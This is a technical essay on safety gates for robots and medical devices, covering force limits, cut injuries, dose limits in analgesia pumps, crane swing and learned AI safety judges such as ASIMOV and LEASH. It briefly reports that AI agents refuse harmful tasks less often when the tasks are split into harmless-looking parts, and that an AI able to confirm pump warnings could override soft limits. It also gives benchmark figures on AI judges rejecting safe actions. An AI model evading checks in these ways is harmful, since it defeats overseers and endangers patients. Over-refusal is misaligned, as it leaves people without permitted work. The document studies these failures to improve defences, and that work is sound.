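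At the lower speeds, the model predicted 280 newtons for every arm. The device recorded between 289 and 427 newtons at a contact point near the robot's base, and between 228 and 292 further out. The more exact mass formula did not help. It allowed the Franka arm a speed of 0.55 metres per second, and the force near the base reached 413 newtons. The team attributes such errors to factors the model omits, including how soon the robot senses a contact and how far it travels while braking. For contacts with the back, however, the model mostly predicted too much force.

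Svarny and colleagues measured 2,250 collisions, with and without a padded cover on the robot. In some cases, the robot could move at four times the speed that ISO/TS 15066 prescribes and still meet the force limits. The padding is part of the reason, because a cover that compresses by 16 millimetres with a stiffness of 3,000 newtons per metre absorbs 0.38 joules, almost as much energy as a hand is allowed to absorb.

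A proof that relies on the formula can therefore be valid even when the real force is 50% above the limit. The uncertain step is converting the arm's energy into the force on a person. Calculating the energy doesn't cause the error, because that calculation involves only the arm.

### Pain thresholds and permitted speeds

The limits in ISO/TS 15066 are based on the onset of pain rather than injury. Zanella and colleagues trace them to earlier recommendations from the German accident insurers and to experiments at the University of Mainz. The Mainz researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when it started to hurt. The doubled limit for brief impacts, which does not apply to the face or skull, is based on other studies that found tissue tolerates more force for a short time. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*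 (2026), the limit tables are now an informative annex to the 2025 revision of ISO 10218.

Pain is a cautious criterion because blunt contact generally hurts before it injures. The force limits vary widely over the body. The limit is 65 newtons for the face and 220 for the thigh, or 440 for the thigh in a brief impact. The masses assumed for body parts vary even more, from 0.6 kilograms for a hand to 75 for the leg of someone standing, who can't quickly move it out of the way.

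Zanella and colleagues calculated how much permitted speed an engineer loses by not knowing the details of a contact. They averaged the permitted speed of the Franka arm without a tool over many postures and directions. The baseline in the table assumes a free body part and the posture-dependent mass. The other columns show the percentage of that speed that remains under more cautious assumptions, where "clamped" also means the lower force limits for lasting contact.

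| Body part | Baseline speed | Fixed mass estimate | Clamped | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 2.21 m/s | 90% | 26% | 14% |
| Chest | 1.55 m/s | 57% | 49% | 27% |
| Face | 0.217 m/s | 70% | 85% | 47% |

The hand speeds are higher than in the worked example because Zanella and colleagues appear to have allowed about 400 newtons on the hand rather than 280. Putting their figures back into the formula gives that force. The percentages are more informative than the speeds.

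A gate without information about which part of the body the arm might hit must use the speed limit for a clamped face. With the fixed mass estimate, that limit is 0.10 metres per second, or 5% of the limit for a free hand. Such a gate needs no camera, and within the model its limit protects people in every posture against painful blunt contacts. But it also makes the robot very slow, so some engineers have the gate compute during operation whether a contact could clamp someone.

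Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* that a heavy robot can exceed the force limits even below 0.25 metres per second, the speed under which the final draft of the revised ISO 10218 treats any contact as safe. With the values for a clamped hand, a robot can exceed the limits once its effective mass is above about 17 kilograms.

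### Sharp tools

Contacts with equal energy can have very different effects. Zanella and colleagues compare a needle with a foam ball. The needle concentrates the energy, producing a pressure above 1,000 newtons per square centimetre and sharp pain, while the ball spreads it out, producing a pressure below 50 and little or no pain. If a limit applies to pressure, the permitted force and speed are both proportional to the area of contact.

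The Mainz experiments don't cover sharp objects, and volunteers can't take part in tests that cut them. In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (2024), Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues used pig claws and chicken drumsticks in place of clamped hands. They dropped weights of 0.5 to 8 kilograms, tipped with a wedge, a pointed corner or a sheet 1.5 millimetres thick, at up to 2 metres per second. The weights hit pig claws 351 times and chicken drumsticks 117 times.

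The pointed corner cut chicken skin at an average of 78 newtons, far below the 280 that the specification allows for brief contact with the hand. On pig claws the average was 496 newtons, with a standard deviation of 391, so some of those cuts probably also occurred below 280. Human skin is between the two. It is about 2.3 millimetres thick on the back of the hand, compared with 0.6 to 1.5 for chicken and 1 to 6 for pig, and the heat treatment of pigs after slaughter toughens their skin further. The team concluded that a robot could avoid causing open wounds at speeds below about 0.5 metres per second if its effective mass was low enough. In a trial with a screwdriver at 0.1 metres per second and a circuit board at 0.2, none of 29 successful impacts broke the skin.

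*Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (Kirschner, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports 720 impacts simulating a robot hitting a hand that can move away. In each, a pendulum representing the robot swung into another carrying a pig's foot. With the lighter of two simulated human arms, a pointed corner cut the skin in 54% of impacts at speeds up to 2 metres per second, 25% of those up to 1 metre per second, and none of those up to 0.5. With the heavier arm, it cut the skin in 17% of impacts even at speeds up to 0.5 metres per second. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (Kirschner, Huber and colleagues, 2026) added 1,080 impacts at an angle, which caused fewer injuries than head-on ones. There were 80 cuts when the tool struck at 70 degrees and 27 at 45 degrees, along with abrasions that had not appeared in the earlier tests.

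Thumm and colleagues turned the two 2024 data sets into energy limits for a robot's controller. The last column gives the speed at which a 10-kilogram robot reaches the limit for a clamped hand.

| Shape | Limit, free hand | Limit, clamped hand | Speed at 10 kg, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J | 0.49 J | 0.31 m/s |
| Wedge | 2.0 J | 0.05 J | 0.10 m/s |
| Pointed corner | 0.375 J | 0.02 J | 0.06 m/s |
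| Thin sheet | 0.9 J | 0.11 J | 0.15 m/s |

The limits allow a wedge to hit a free hand with four times the energy allowed for a blunt surface. The blunt limit marks the onset of pain in people, whereas the limits for the other shapes mark skin damage in pigs, so a contact within the wedge's limit could still be quite painful. For clamped contacts, the limit for a pointed corner is one twenty-fifth of the blunt limit. Thumm and colleagues conclude that the ISO limits are too high to prevent skin damage from sharp, clamped contacts.

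They also summarise the experiments as showing that serious skin injuries occur at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher when the hand is free than when it is clamped. Kirschner, Yang and colleagues had themselves reported only that the masses and speeds that cause injury were more than twice as high. Because energy grows with the square of speed, the energy limits in the table correspond to speeds about three to six times higher for a robot of a given mass. In all these sources, a free hand is injured at higher speeds than a clamped one, but how much higher is still uncertain.

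A local check can use the shape of a permanently mounted tool if an engineer has entered it in the device model. But the shape of an object the gripper has just picked up and the position of the hand are facts about the surroundings.

### The blade

None of the shapes in these tests was as sharp as a knife; even the wedge had an angle of 90 degrees. If 20 millimetres of a blade's edge touch a clamped hand and the edge is 0.01 millimetres wide, the contact area is 0.002 square centimetres. If the hand's limit of 280 newtons applies to a full square centimetre, the proportional limit for the blade is 0.56 newtons. To stay within it, a 10-kilogram robot would have to move at less than 0.7 millimetres per second, with a kinetic energy of about two millionths of a joule. This calculation applies a rule for blunt contacts far beyond the evidence for it, but a more exact figure would hardly make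 the limit practical.

Even that limit would not protect the hand, because it covers only the kinetic energy the arm has on contact, and the motors can keep supplying more energy after that. A steady push of 40 newtons is harmless from a flat surface, but under this edge it produces a pressure of 20,000 newtons per square centimetre, twenty times the pressure in the needle example. A force limit low enough to protect skin would also prevent the blade from cutting a carrot. A person can also cut themselves by moving a hand along a stationary blade, which has no kinetic energy.

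Designers of meat-cutting robots therefore rely on knowing where hands are. The robot in *Safely and Autonomously Cutting Meat with a Collaborative Robot Arm* (2024) keeps its knife within a region above the cutting board so that people nearby know where it can go. The one in *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing* (2025) pauses when a hand enters certain areas, and a force sensor in the knife's mount measures resistance to the blade. Its developers had earlier built a knife with proximity sensors, which could detect contact but not tell one object from another.

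## Harm built up from commands that are each permitted

A gate can check most limits on speed, position, force and energy one command at a time. But some harm builds up over several commands that are each within the limits. A dose of morphine that dulls pain can stop a patient's breathing if a pump repeats it too often. A series of gentle accelerations can set a crane's load swinging dangerously. A cleaning robot can safely pour either bleach or ammonia into an empty bucket, but pouring in both produces toxic gas.

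### What a gate without memory can enforce

A gate without memory compares each command $u_i$, together with the device state $x_i$ at that moment, with a set $S$ of permitted pairs. It lets through the traces

$$P_S=\{\sigma : (x_i,u_i)\in S \text{ for every } i\}.$$

To test whether a rule has this form, one can collect every pair of state and command that occurs in some compliant trace, then consider every trace that the device can produce from these pairs, in any order and number. If all these traces comply, the gate can enforce the rule by using the collected pairs as $S$. If any of them breaks the rule, no choice of $S$ is exactly right, because leaving out any pair would block compliant traces and including them all would permit the violation.

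A speed limit passes this test because any sequence of slow movements is slow. A limit of 10 milligrams in total fails it, because a 1-milligram dose can occur in a compliant trace but eleven in a row exceed the limit. The pump's sensors may read the same before each dose, in which case a gate without memory must either allow every such dose, and therefore any total, or refuse them all.

If the gate stores the total $T$ delivered so far, it can again check one command at a time, using the rule $T + u \le 10$. The limit is then local to the device and its memory together. Two histories can share a memory state only if every possible continuation would get the same verdict after both. With doses of 1 milligram, only the totals from 0 to 10 need separate states, which fit in four bits. Schneider's security automata keep this kind of record in their states.

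### Dose limits in a patient-controlled pump

Hospitals use limits with memory in pumps for *patient-controlled analgesia* (PCA). The patient presses a button to receive a small dose, or *bolus*, of a painkiller, usually an opioid such as morphine (Califano, Caldonazzo and colleagues, 2026, *Patient-Controlled Analgesia in ICU*). Some pumps also deliver a constant *basal* flow. The table shows the settings reported in *Ethnicity and OPRM variant independently predict pain perception and patient-controlled analgesia usage* for patients recovering from surgery, who had no basal flow.

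| Setting | Value | What the pump has to store |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each dose | 1 mg | Nothing |
| Lockout (shortest time between doses) | 5 minutes | Time of the last dose |
| Hourly limit | 10 mg | Times of the last ten doses |

The lockout gives each dose time to take effect before the patient can have another. The lockout alone would allow 12 milligrams an hour, so the hourly limit is stricter for a patient who presses constantly. According to UCSF's *Patient-Controlled Analgesia (PCA)*, the hourly limit also counts the basal flow and any extra doses from a clinician. Doyle wrote in *PCA Overdose* (2005) that lockouts were usually 5 to 10 minutes and that only some pump models had cumulative limits.

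To allow at most ten doses in any hour, the pump checks that the tenth most recent dose is at least an hour old before giving another. A simpler design that counted doses and reset the counter on the hour would let a patient receive ten doses between 10:10 and 10:55 and ten more between 11:00 and 11:45. The patient would then get 12 milligrams in the hour from 10:10, the same amount the lockout alone would allow.

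### Drug that is already on its way

The SAnToS group at Kansas State University wrote *Open PCA Pump Requirements*, a detailed specification for a patient-controlled analgesia pump, for research rather than clinical use. It requires the pump to refuse any bolus that would bring the total dose in a set period above the drug's limit. In *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements with Event Calculus*, Vašíček, Arias and colleagues (2024) translated the specification into logic and used software to search for overdoses. The software found one in which every bolus had passed the check.

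As a simplified example, suppose the limit is 6 millilitres in any four hours, the basal flow is 1 millilitre an hour and each bolus is 1 millilitre. A patient who takes five boluses in the first hour has received 6 millilitres by the end of it, so all five pass. At that point, the four-hour window still includes three hours before the pump started, when no drug was flowing. Over the next three hours, the window moves past that period and the basal flow adds 3 millilitres, so the total reaches 9 millilitres even though the patient has not pressed the button again.

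The specification had no check on basal flow, and its writers confirmed that they had left it out by accident. The mistake resembles stopping an arm at the edge of a keep-out zone without allowing for its braking distance. One repair is to cut the basal flow when the total reaches the limit, but that could leave a patient who took many early boluses without pain relief later. Vašíček and colleagues instead reserve room for a full window of basal flow. If $B$ is the limit, $r$ the basal rate and $W$ the length of the window, the boluses in any window may add up to at most

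$$B - rW = 6 - 1 \times 4 = 2\ \text{millilitres}.$$

For the simplified pump, the proof takes one line, because the basal flow adds at most 4 millilitres in any four hours and the boluses add at most 2. For the full specification, the software found no overdose after the repair, but it searched only certain sequences of events, so this was not a proof.

When a pump reaches its limit, the specification calls for reducing the flow to 1 millilitre an hour rather than stopping it, to keep the needle from clotting. The total can therefore keep rising after the pump has rejected a bolus request, and the limit has to allow for this flow too.

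### Limits that staff can override

Smart infusion pumps in hospitals compare programmed doses with a *drug library*, a table of limits for each drug. A *hard limit* blocks the infusion until someone changes the dose or stops using the library. A *soft limit* triggers a warning that staff can override.

*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Staff overrode 92.9% of soft-limit warnings. The researchers, who work for the pump manufacturer Baxter, suggest that staff had good reason to give many of the doses that triggered warnings. The data don't show which overrides led to harm.

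Hard limits stop some very large errors. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* reports that they blocked 160 attempts to exceed them in a neonatal intensive care unit, some at 7 to 29 times the maximum dose. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts in Bogotá to set noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, at up to 280 micrograms per kilogram per minute, when the limit was 0.8.

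However, staff in those units ran 34% of infusions without the drug library, so its limits did not apply. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* reports a similar bypass rate elsewhere and describes a hospital that loosened some limits after finding them too restrictive. If an AI system programmed the pump and could also confirm its warnings, it could override a soft limit by sending one more message.

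### What the pump does not measure

A pump measures out millilitres and converts them to milligrams using the concentration that someone has entered. If the entered concentration is 1 milligram per millilitre but the actual concentration is 5, an hourly limit of 10 milligrams allows 50 milligrams. Doyle lists this mistake among the known causes of overdoses. Adding a four-hour limit would not help, because the pump would calculate it from the same wrong number. Scanning the cartridge's label would prevent the mistake if the label is right.

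The patient may also be getting drugs from elsewhere. *Safety and monitoring of patient-controlled intravenous analgesia*, a study of German hospitals, points to incidents involving other sedatives or an additional opioid infusion. If the infusion comes from a second pump, each pump can stay within its limit while the total is too high, and neither gate receives that total.

Nor does a limit on delivery directly limit the amount of drug in the body. Suppose the body clears half of a drug every three hours. If a pump delivers it steadily at 10 milligrams an hour, the amount in the body rises over about a day towards

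$$\frac{10}{(\ln 2)/3} \approx 43\ \text{milligrams}.$$

If kidney disease doubles the clearing time, the amount is 87 milligrams. A gate could track this amount with a single stored number that decays over time, but it would need the patient's own clearing rate. Califano and colleagues list kidney and liver impairment among the factors that make PCA riskier, along with old age, obesity and untreated sleep apnoea.

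The button normally provides some protection, because a heavily sedated patient doesn't press it. As Michael Cohen of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices explained in Drug Topics, a relative or nurse who presses it for the patient bypasses this safeguard. The pump receives the same signal whoever presses the button. *A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia (VPIA)* describes an experimental pump that addresses part of the problem by measuring oxygen levels and pulse. The pump pauses if either crosses a safety threshold, then resumes with a longer lockout.

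### A crane and its swinging load

Adding up commands does not help with a crane, because the danger depends on how their timing matches the load's swing. Suppose a load hangs on a rope of length $L = 10$ metres from a trolley that can accelerate at up to 0.2 metres per second squared in either direction. For small swings, the rope's angle $\theta$ from the vertical follows

$$L\ddot\theta = -g\theta - a(t),$$

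where $a(t)$ is the trolley's acceleration and $g$ is 9.81 metres per second squared.

While the trolley accelerates steadily at $a$, the load swings around a tilted position, $a/g$ or 1.2 degrees behind the vertical. A load that starts at rest swings back to twice that angle in 3.2 seconds. If the trolley reverses its acceleration at that moment, the centre of the swing jumps to the other side of the vertical. The load is now three times $a/g$ from the new centre, so it swings through to four times $a/g$ on the far side. Every well-timed reversal adds the same amount, and after $n$ half-swings the angle is

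$$\theta_n = 2n\,\frac{a}{g}.$$

After ten half-swings, which take 32 seconds, the load swings out to about 23 degrees and reaches 4 metres to the side of the trolley. The swing's energy grows with the square of the number of half-swings. For a one-tonne load, it rises from 82 joules after the first to about 8,000 after the tenth. The trolley stays within its acceleration limit throughout and never moves faster than 0.63 metres per second.

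If the trolley instead held each acceleration for a full swing of 6.3 seconds, the load would hang still at every reversal. To distinguish the two patterns, the gate needs a model that includes the load. The gate stores the angle and speed of the swing and uses the equation to update them after each command. These two numbers summarise a command history of any length.

The gate then passes a command only if the trolley could still stop afterwards without the swing exceeding a limit. The check has to include the stop because braking also makes the load swing. With a limit of 5 degrees, the gate would allow the first two half-swings, to 2.3 and 4.7 degrees, and cut the third short.

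The calculation depends on the length of the rope. If the rope is 11 metres long and the model assumes 10, the predicted swing drifts out of step with the real one, and after 68 seconds the model predicts that the load is moving left when it is moving right. Measuring the rope's length as it unwinds would correct this. With a sensor for the rope's angle and speed, the gate would not need the command history, because it could measure the swing instead of reconstructing it. The sensor would also detect swings caused by wind, which the command history does not include.

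### Bleach and ammonia

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) observes that someone who asks a robot to clean the kitchen expects it not to mix bleach and ammonia, without being told. A volume limit can't express this rule, because small amounts of the two may be harmless in separate buckets but dangerous in the same one.

The gate needs a record of what is in each container. For two cleaning agents this takes two bits per container, and the gate blocks any command to pour in one if the record shows the other. A laboratory with 100 chemicals would still need very little computer memory: 100 bits per container and a table covering 4,950 pairs, plus any combinations of three or more that are dangerous only together.

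The record may be incomplete, because it lists only what the robot has poured. Suppose the robot receives the same commands, reads the same joint angles and has the same history on two mornings, but on the second someone has left bleach in the bucket. Pouring in ammonia would be dangerous on the second morning, but the gate has the same information as on the first, when it was safe. The property is therefore not local, even for a device with a perfect memory of its own actions.

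For the drug total and the crane, a gate with memory and an adequate model can check what the device itself does. For the bucket, the gate needs outside information, such as a sensor reading or a person's report. The gate could require the robot to rinse every container before use, but it would then rely on the rinse having worked.

### Resets, split sessions and slow drift

If a gate loses its running total in a restart, the sender may be able to use the full limit again. If the PCA pump cleared its hourly total, a patient who had just received ten doses could receive ten more over the next 45 minutes. KSU SAnToS requires the pump to keep its event log for at least 1,000 hours after someone unplugs it, so software could rebuild the total from the log before allowing another dose. The log may overwrite entries older than 30 days, which doesn't affect an hourly limit but means that a lifetime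 limit needs its own stored total.

If the record is missing, the cautious assumption is that the sender has used the whole budget, so the gate should wait one full window. The specified pump effectively did the opposite by assuming that no drug had been given before it started. The pump itself had given none, but the patient might have come straight from another pump. A small cartridge is a cruder safeguard that needs no memory. If it holds 30 milligrams, the pump can't deliver more than that until someone replaces the cartridge, however often the pump restarts.

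A sender can also divide a job between sessions, accounts or devices. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (*Hidden in Plain Sight*, 2026) found that AI agents refused harmful tasks much less often when the tasks were split into harmless-looking parts. For physical commands, a budget should therefore be counted per patient or container, not per session. The gate also has to keep its own record of commands, because a sender that supplied the history could leave some out.

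Rules that compare each command only with the previous one don't catch slow drift. Souza and colleagues describe warnings that appear when a new infusion rate differs from the current one by more than a set percentage. With a threshold of 50%, seven successive increases of 40% would raise the rate more than tenfold without a warning. A hard limit on the rate would prevent this, as would comparing each new rate with the rate several hours earlier.

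An hourly budget has a similar weakness, since a sender can stay just below it for days. Designers can add a second budget over a longer period. *Acute Pain Management* describes a device worn on the skin that delivered 40 micrograms of the opioid fentanyl per dose, with limits of 6 doses an hour and 80 in 24 hours. The hourly limit alone would have allowed 5.76 milligrams a day, and the daily limit reduced this to 3.2. But staff had to replace the device every 24 hours. If each new device started its own count, a patient could take most of one device's doses late in its 24 hours and most of the next one's soon afterwards.

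### What tighter budgets cost

For a patient with a PCA pump, a refused dose can mean more pain, and a longer lockout makes the treatment less effective. Staff can check for this by dividing the number of button presses by the number of doses delivered. According to *A practical guide to acute pain management in children*, a ratio above 2 may mean that the settings are too strict or the pain is poorly controlled. It may also mean that the child has misunderstood when to press. The pump records the same refusals in each case, so someone has to ask.

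In the simplified example, the repair to the pump specification also cuts the boluses available in the first hour from five to two, and pain after an operation may be at its worst during that hour. Waiting an hour after every restart would deprive a patient of up to ten doses.

A gate without memory would have to make the crane's trolley accelerate much more slowly. Suppose friction damps the swing slightly, at 1% of the level that would stop it oscillating. With the worst possible timing of commands, the swing then levels off at about 64 times $a/g$. To keep it below 5 degrees without tracking the load, the gate would have to limit the trolley's acceleration to about 0.013 metres per second squared. The trolley would then take 47 seconds to reach 0.63 metres per second, instead of 3 seconds.

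The cleaning robot's equivalent is to have no ammonia. Most households would lose little, but this would not protect them if someone else had left ammonia in the bucket before the robot added bleach.

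## Harm that depends on the surroundings

The cleaning robot can record what it has poured into a bucket, but not what someone else has left there. An arm that slices bread has the same problem. Its command, joint readings and history can be identical whether a loaf or a hand lies on the board.

### The same-verdict argument

As with the carrot and the finger, a gate that receives the same information for the loaf and the hand must either permit both cuts and allow the injury, or refuse both and leave the bread unsliced. If the gate permits only cuts proven harmless, it must refuse both, because the information it receives is consistent with cutting the hand.

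Refusing at random doesn't help either. If the gate refuses a fraction $p$ of these cuts, it does so equally often in both scenes, so

$$P(\text{pass}\mid\text{hand}) + P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{bread}) = (1-p) + p = 1.$$

If a gate receives the same input in a harmful scene and a harmless one, its rate of missed harm and its rate of false refusal add up to 100%. Lowering the sum requires an input that differs between the scenes. A camera usually provides one, but a hand under a tea towel can look much like a bread roll under the same towel, and the same limit then applies to a gate with a camera.

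Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. In their example, a robot receives only text, and someone tells it to deliver the cake on its back, but the package is actually a bomb. They conclude that no set of rules can catch this without a trustworthy signal from the real world.

### Why a stricter limit is not enough

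One could object that the gate should simply lower its limits until the command is harmless in every scene. This works if the job needs less force than it takes to hurt someone. If $F_{\text{job}}$ is the force the job needs and $F_{\text{harm}}$ is the lowest force that injures, any limit $L$ with

$$F_{\text{job}} \le L < F_{\text{harm}}$$

permits the work and protects people. A robot that sets down cups can often meet this condition. So can some cutting tools. The oscillating saw that doctors use on plaster casts cuts rigid plaster, while soft skin mostly moves with the blade.

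No force limit can make a bread knife both safe and useful, because a limit low enough to protect skin would also stop the blade from cutting a carrot.

Other harms involve no force or speed that a gate could limit. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a robot is told to put a phone in a bowl, but the bowl contains water, which would damage the phone however gently the robot lowered it. *EMBGuard* (2026) gives the example of wiping a sink that has an electric blender in it. A limit strict enough to prevent these accidents would stop the robot from putting phones in bowls or wiping sinks at all.

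### Unsafe commands in safety engineering

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out how the controllers in a system could cause harm. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines an *unsafe control action* as one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. Its main example is a computer that operates an aircraft's wheel brakes. The aircraft needs the brake command when it lands, but the same command during takeoff can send it off the runway. Leveson and Thomas add that engineers would never include a command in the design if it were unsafe in every context.

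The context can include the surroundings, the device's own state, its previous commands and the settings of the current one. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023) gives the example of a computer that shifts a car into Park while the car is moving. A gate with a speed reading could block that command, so the rule can be checked locally. STPA therefore doesn't separate local from non-local properties, but it does require the analyst to name the fact that makes each command unsafe. The analyst can then check whether the gate has access to that fact.

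A missing command also counts as an unsafe control action. Leveson and Thomas list four types of unsafe control action and call the list provably complete. A controller can fail to provide a command, provide one that causes harm, provide it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The table applies these types to an arm that slices a loaf while a person holds the other end. The last column assumes that the gate knows where the hand is.

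| Type | Unsafe control action | Can refusing commands prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Provided | The arm cuts while a hand is under the blade | Yes |
| Not provided | The arm doesn't lift the blade when a hand slides under it | No |
| Too late | The arm lifts the blade after it has reached the hand | No |
| Stopped too soon | The arm stops lifting while the hand can still touch the blade | No |
| Applied too long | The arm finishes the slice and keeps cutting towards the fingers | Yes, if the gate can end the stroke |

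Three of the five need the gate to make the arm lift the blade. A safe stop isn't enough, because it can leave the blade on a hand. The time available is also short, since a blade descending at 0.25 metres per second reaches a hand 50 millimetres below it in 0.2 seconds.

Leveson and Thomas require the context to describe the actual situation rather than what the controller believes. For example, "the arm cuts while a hand is under the blade" is an unsafe control action, and a camera mistaking the hand for bread is one possible cause. The analyst then turns each unsafe control action into a requirement, such as "the arm must not cut while a hand is under the blade". STPA therefore produces a list of the facts a gate needs, but the designer still has to find a source for them.

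### Physical and semantic safety

Roboticists draw a related distinction between physical and semantic safety. Sinha and colleagues define physical safety as keeping the robot and its environment out of unsafe physical states, such as collisions. Semantic safety covers common-sense constraints that depend on what objects are and what people do with them. Their examples of violations include giving a one-year-old a whole blueberry and draping a blanket over a space heater. The robot could safely make much the same movements if the child were older or if the heater were a stool of the same shape.

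This distinction doesn't match the one between local and non-local properties. Avoiding a person who walks past is part of physical safety, but joint readings don't show where the person is. The knife example involves both kinds of safety. Keeping the blade away from a hand is a geometric problem once the hand's position is known, but telling a hand from a bread roll requires recognising the object.

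Sinha and colleagues see the two kinds as ends of a spectrum, which differ in how much the judgement depends on context and how long the harm takes to appear. A collision injures at once, and recognising the danger requires little understanding of the scene. A blanket on a heater may take much longer to catch fire, and only someone who knows what heaters do will see the danger.

Delay makes such harm harder for a gate to catch, because checking the next control step reveals no problem with the blanket. But it also gives someone time to remove the blanket, while a cut leaves no time to intervene. Sinha and colleagues leave open whether one set of methods can cover the whole spectrum. They consider it infeasible to list every semantic constraint, which is one reason researchers have turned to AI models that learn such constraints from data.

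### How well learned judges recognise harm

A learned judge is a model that takes a proposed action and a picture or description of the scene, and predicts whether the action is acceptable. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the ASIMOV benchmark to test such judges. They used AI to add hazards, such as a small child next to a robot, to photographs of ordinary rooms. They also used it to write scenarios based on American hospital injury reports. The judge classified instructions as undesirable or not, and its score was the share of its answers that matched people's.

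They also gave the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, sets of written rules called constitutions. With the best set, which AI had generated from the pictures and then amended, the judge agreed with people 84.3% of the time, averaged over two tests. In normal use, agreement was 87.7%, compared with 83.6% without any rules. In the other test, the prompt told the model to treat good as bad but still obey its rules, and agreement was 80.9%, compared with 33.6% without any rules. The rules therefore added about 47 percentage points under that prompt but only about four in normal use.

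ASIMOV is an imperfect test of whether judges consider the surroundings, because many of its instructions are clearly good or bad without the picture. Sermanet and colleagues therefore added by hand a smaller set of instructions whose answers depend on the picture, such as "Place finger under this".

They also tried nearly the same blade example on live video. They had the judge assess using the tool on the left on whatever was on the board. With a knife as the tool, the judge estimated a 0% chance of a rule violation when the board held a banana and 92% when it held a hand. But on another occasion it flagged cutting the banana because one of its rules protected fragile items.

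*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the two errors in the same-verdict argument. It changes the properties of objects in simulated homes so that an action becomes safe or dangerous. For example, wiping a stove burner is safe when the burner is cold and off. Nine models then judged 500 safe and 500 unsafe cases. The table gives the error rates for six of the models, calculated from the published results.

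| Model | Harmful actions missed | Safe actions rejected | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.2% | 6.6% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.6% | 16.0% | 18.6% |
| Gemini-3-pro | 0.8% | 22.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 3.6% | 21.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 10.4% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.4% | 40.4% | 70.8% |

A judge that ignored the scene would score about 100% in the last column if the same actions were equally common among the safe and unsafe cases. All six models did better, so information about the scene helps. But Gemini-3-pro, which missed the least harm, rejected more than a fifth of the safe actions.

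Farag and colleagues also gave these models an accurate written description of every object, which a robot relying on cameras lacks. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0. Three leading models of the time identified the most likely injury in written scenarios with an average accuracy of 92.3%, but the best score for judging how an action would change the risk was only 74%. Accuracy was also lower on video than on text, with a gap of 40% for GPT-5.

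Newer models still restrict many safe actions. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed models AI-generated scenes and asked them to choose whether to proceed, refuse, ask a question or proceed with precautions. Claude Opus 5.5 proceeded without precautions in 4.6% of the cases that called for another response, and GPT-6 Astra in 6.5%. When it was safe to proceed without precautions, they did not do so in 49.2% and 41.7% of cases, respectively. Some of these errors were unnecessary questions or precautions, which hinder the task less than a refusal does.

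Cui and colleagues counted a decision as complete only if the model chose the right response, identified the danger, and proposed a workable next step. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on single images, at 56.1%.

Judges also have to act in time. Jindal and colleagues asked models to identify the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury shown in a video. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos. In half a second, the blade in the earlier example would travel 125 millimetres.

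*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced another successor, ASIMOV-Agentic. It tests whether a model that supervises a robot refuses unsafe actions, recognises tasks it can't do and asks for human help when uncertain. The survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that benchmarks for timely intervention still don't measure the whole delay between danger and response on real robots.

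### Three gates on a real robot

LEASH puts a learned judge between an AI planner and a robot arm. Zhu and colleagues use a fast model called Jev, which receives the current camera images, the robot's state, a short history and 13 written safety rules. It returns a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning safer. The judge is consulted at three gates:

1. The *task gate* checks the user's instruction before planning starts and can end the task. The score must exceed 0.5.
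2. The *action gate* checks each action the planner proposes, also with a threshold of 0.5. If it refuses, the planner has to propose something else or give up.
3. The *commit gate* checks again just before the gripper opens or the robot pours, because the scene may have changed since the action began. Its threshold is 0.3.

The team tested LEASH on a six-joint arm with two cameras and 13 tasks, running each task once per configuration. They used silicone knives, imitation liquids and a mannequin in place of a person. They counted a run as harmful if it caused damage or probably would have without intervention, for example by carrying a knife over a hand.

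| Planner | Harmful runs without LEASH | Harmful runs with LEASH | Safe successes without LEASH | Safe successes with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 13 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 of 13 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 13 | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 of 13 | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10 of 13 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Thirteen runs without harm are weak evidence of a low harm rate. If the runs were a random sample, a true rate of 20% would still produce no harm about one time in twenty. The simulation provides stronger evidence, because LEASH reduced the share of harmful runs with GPT-6 Astra from 11.2% to zero in 276 runs. That would make a true rate above about 1% unlikely for similar tasks.

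The gates account for only part of the improvement, because LEASH also gives the 13 rules to the planner, which had no such rules in the comparison runs. In simulation, the task gate blocked only about 52% of the unsafe instructions, and the planner caught many of the others. The gate missed harm far more often than it refused safe work, since the published accuracy implies that it wrongly blocked only about 1% of acceptable instructions.

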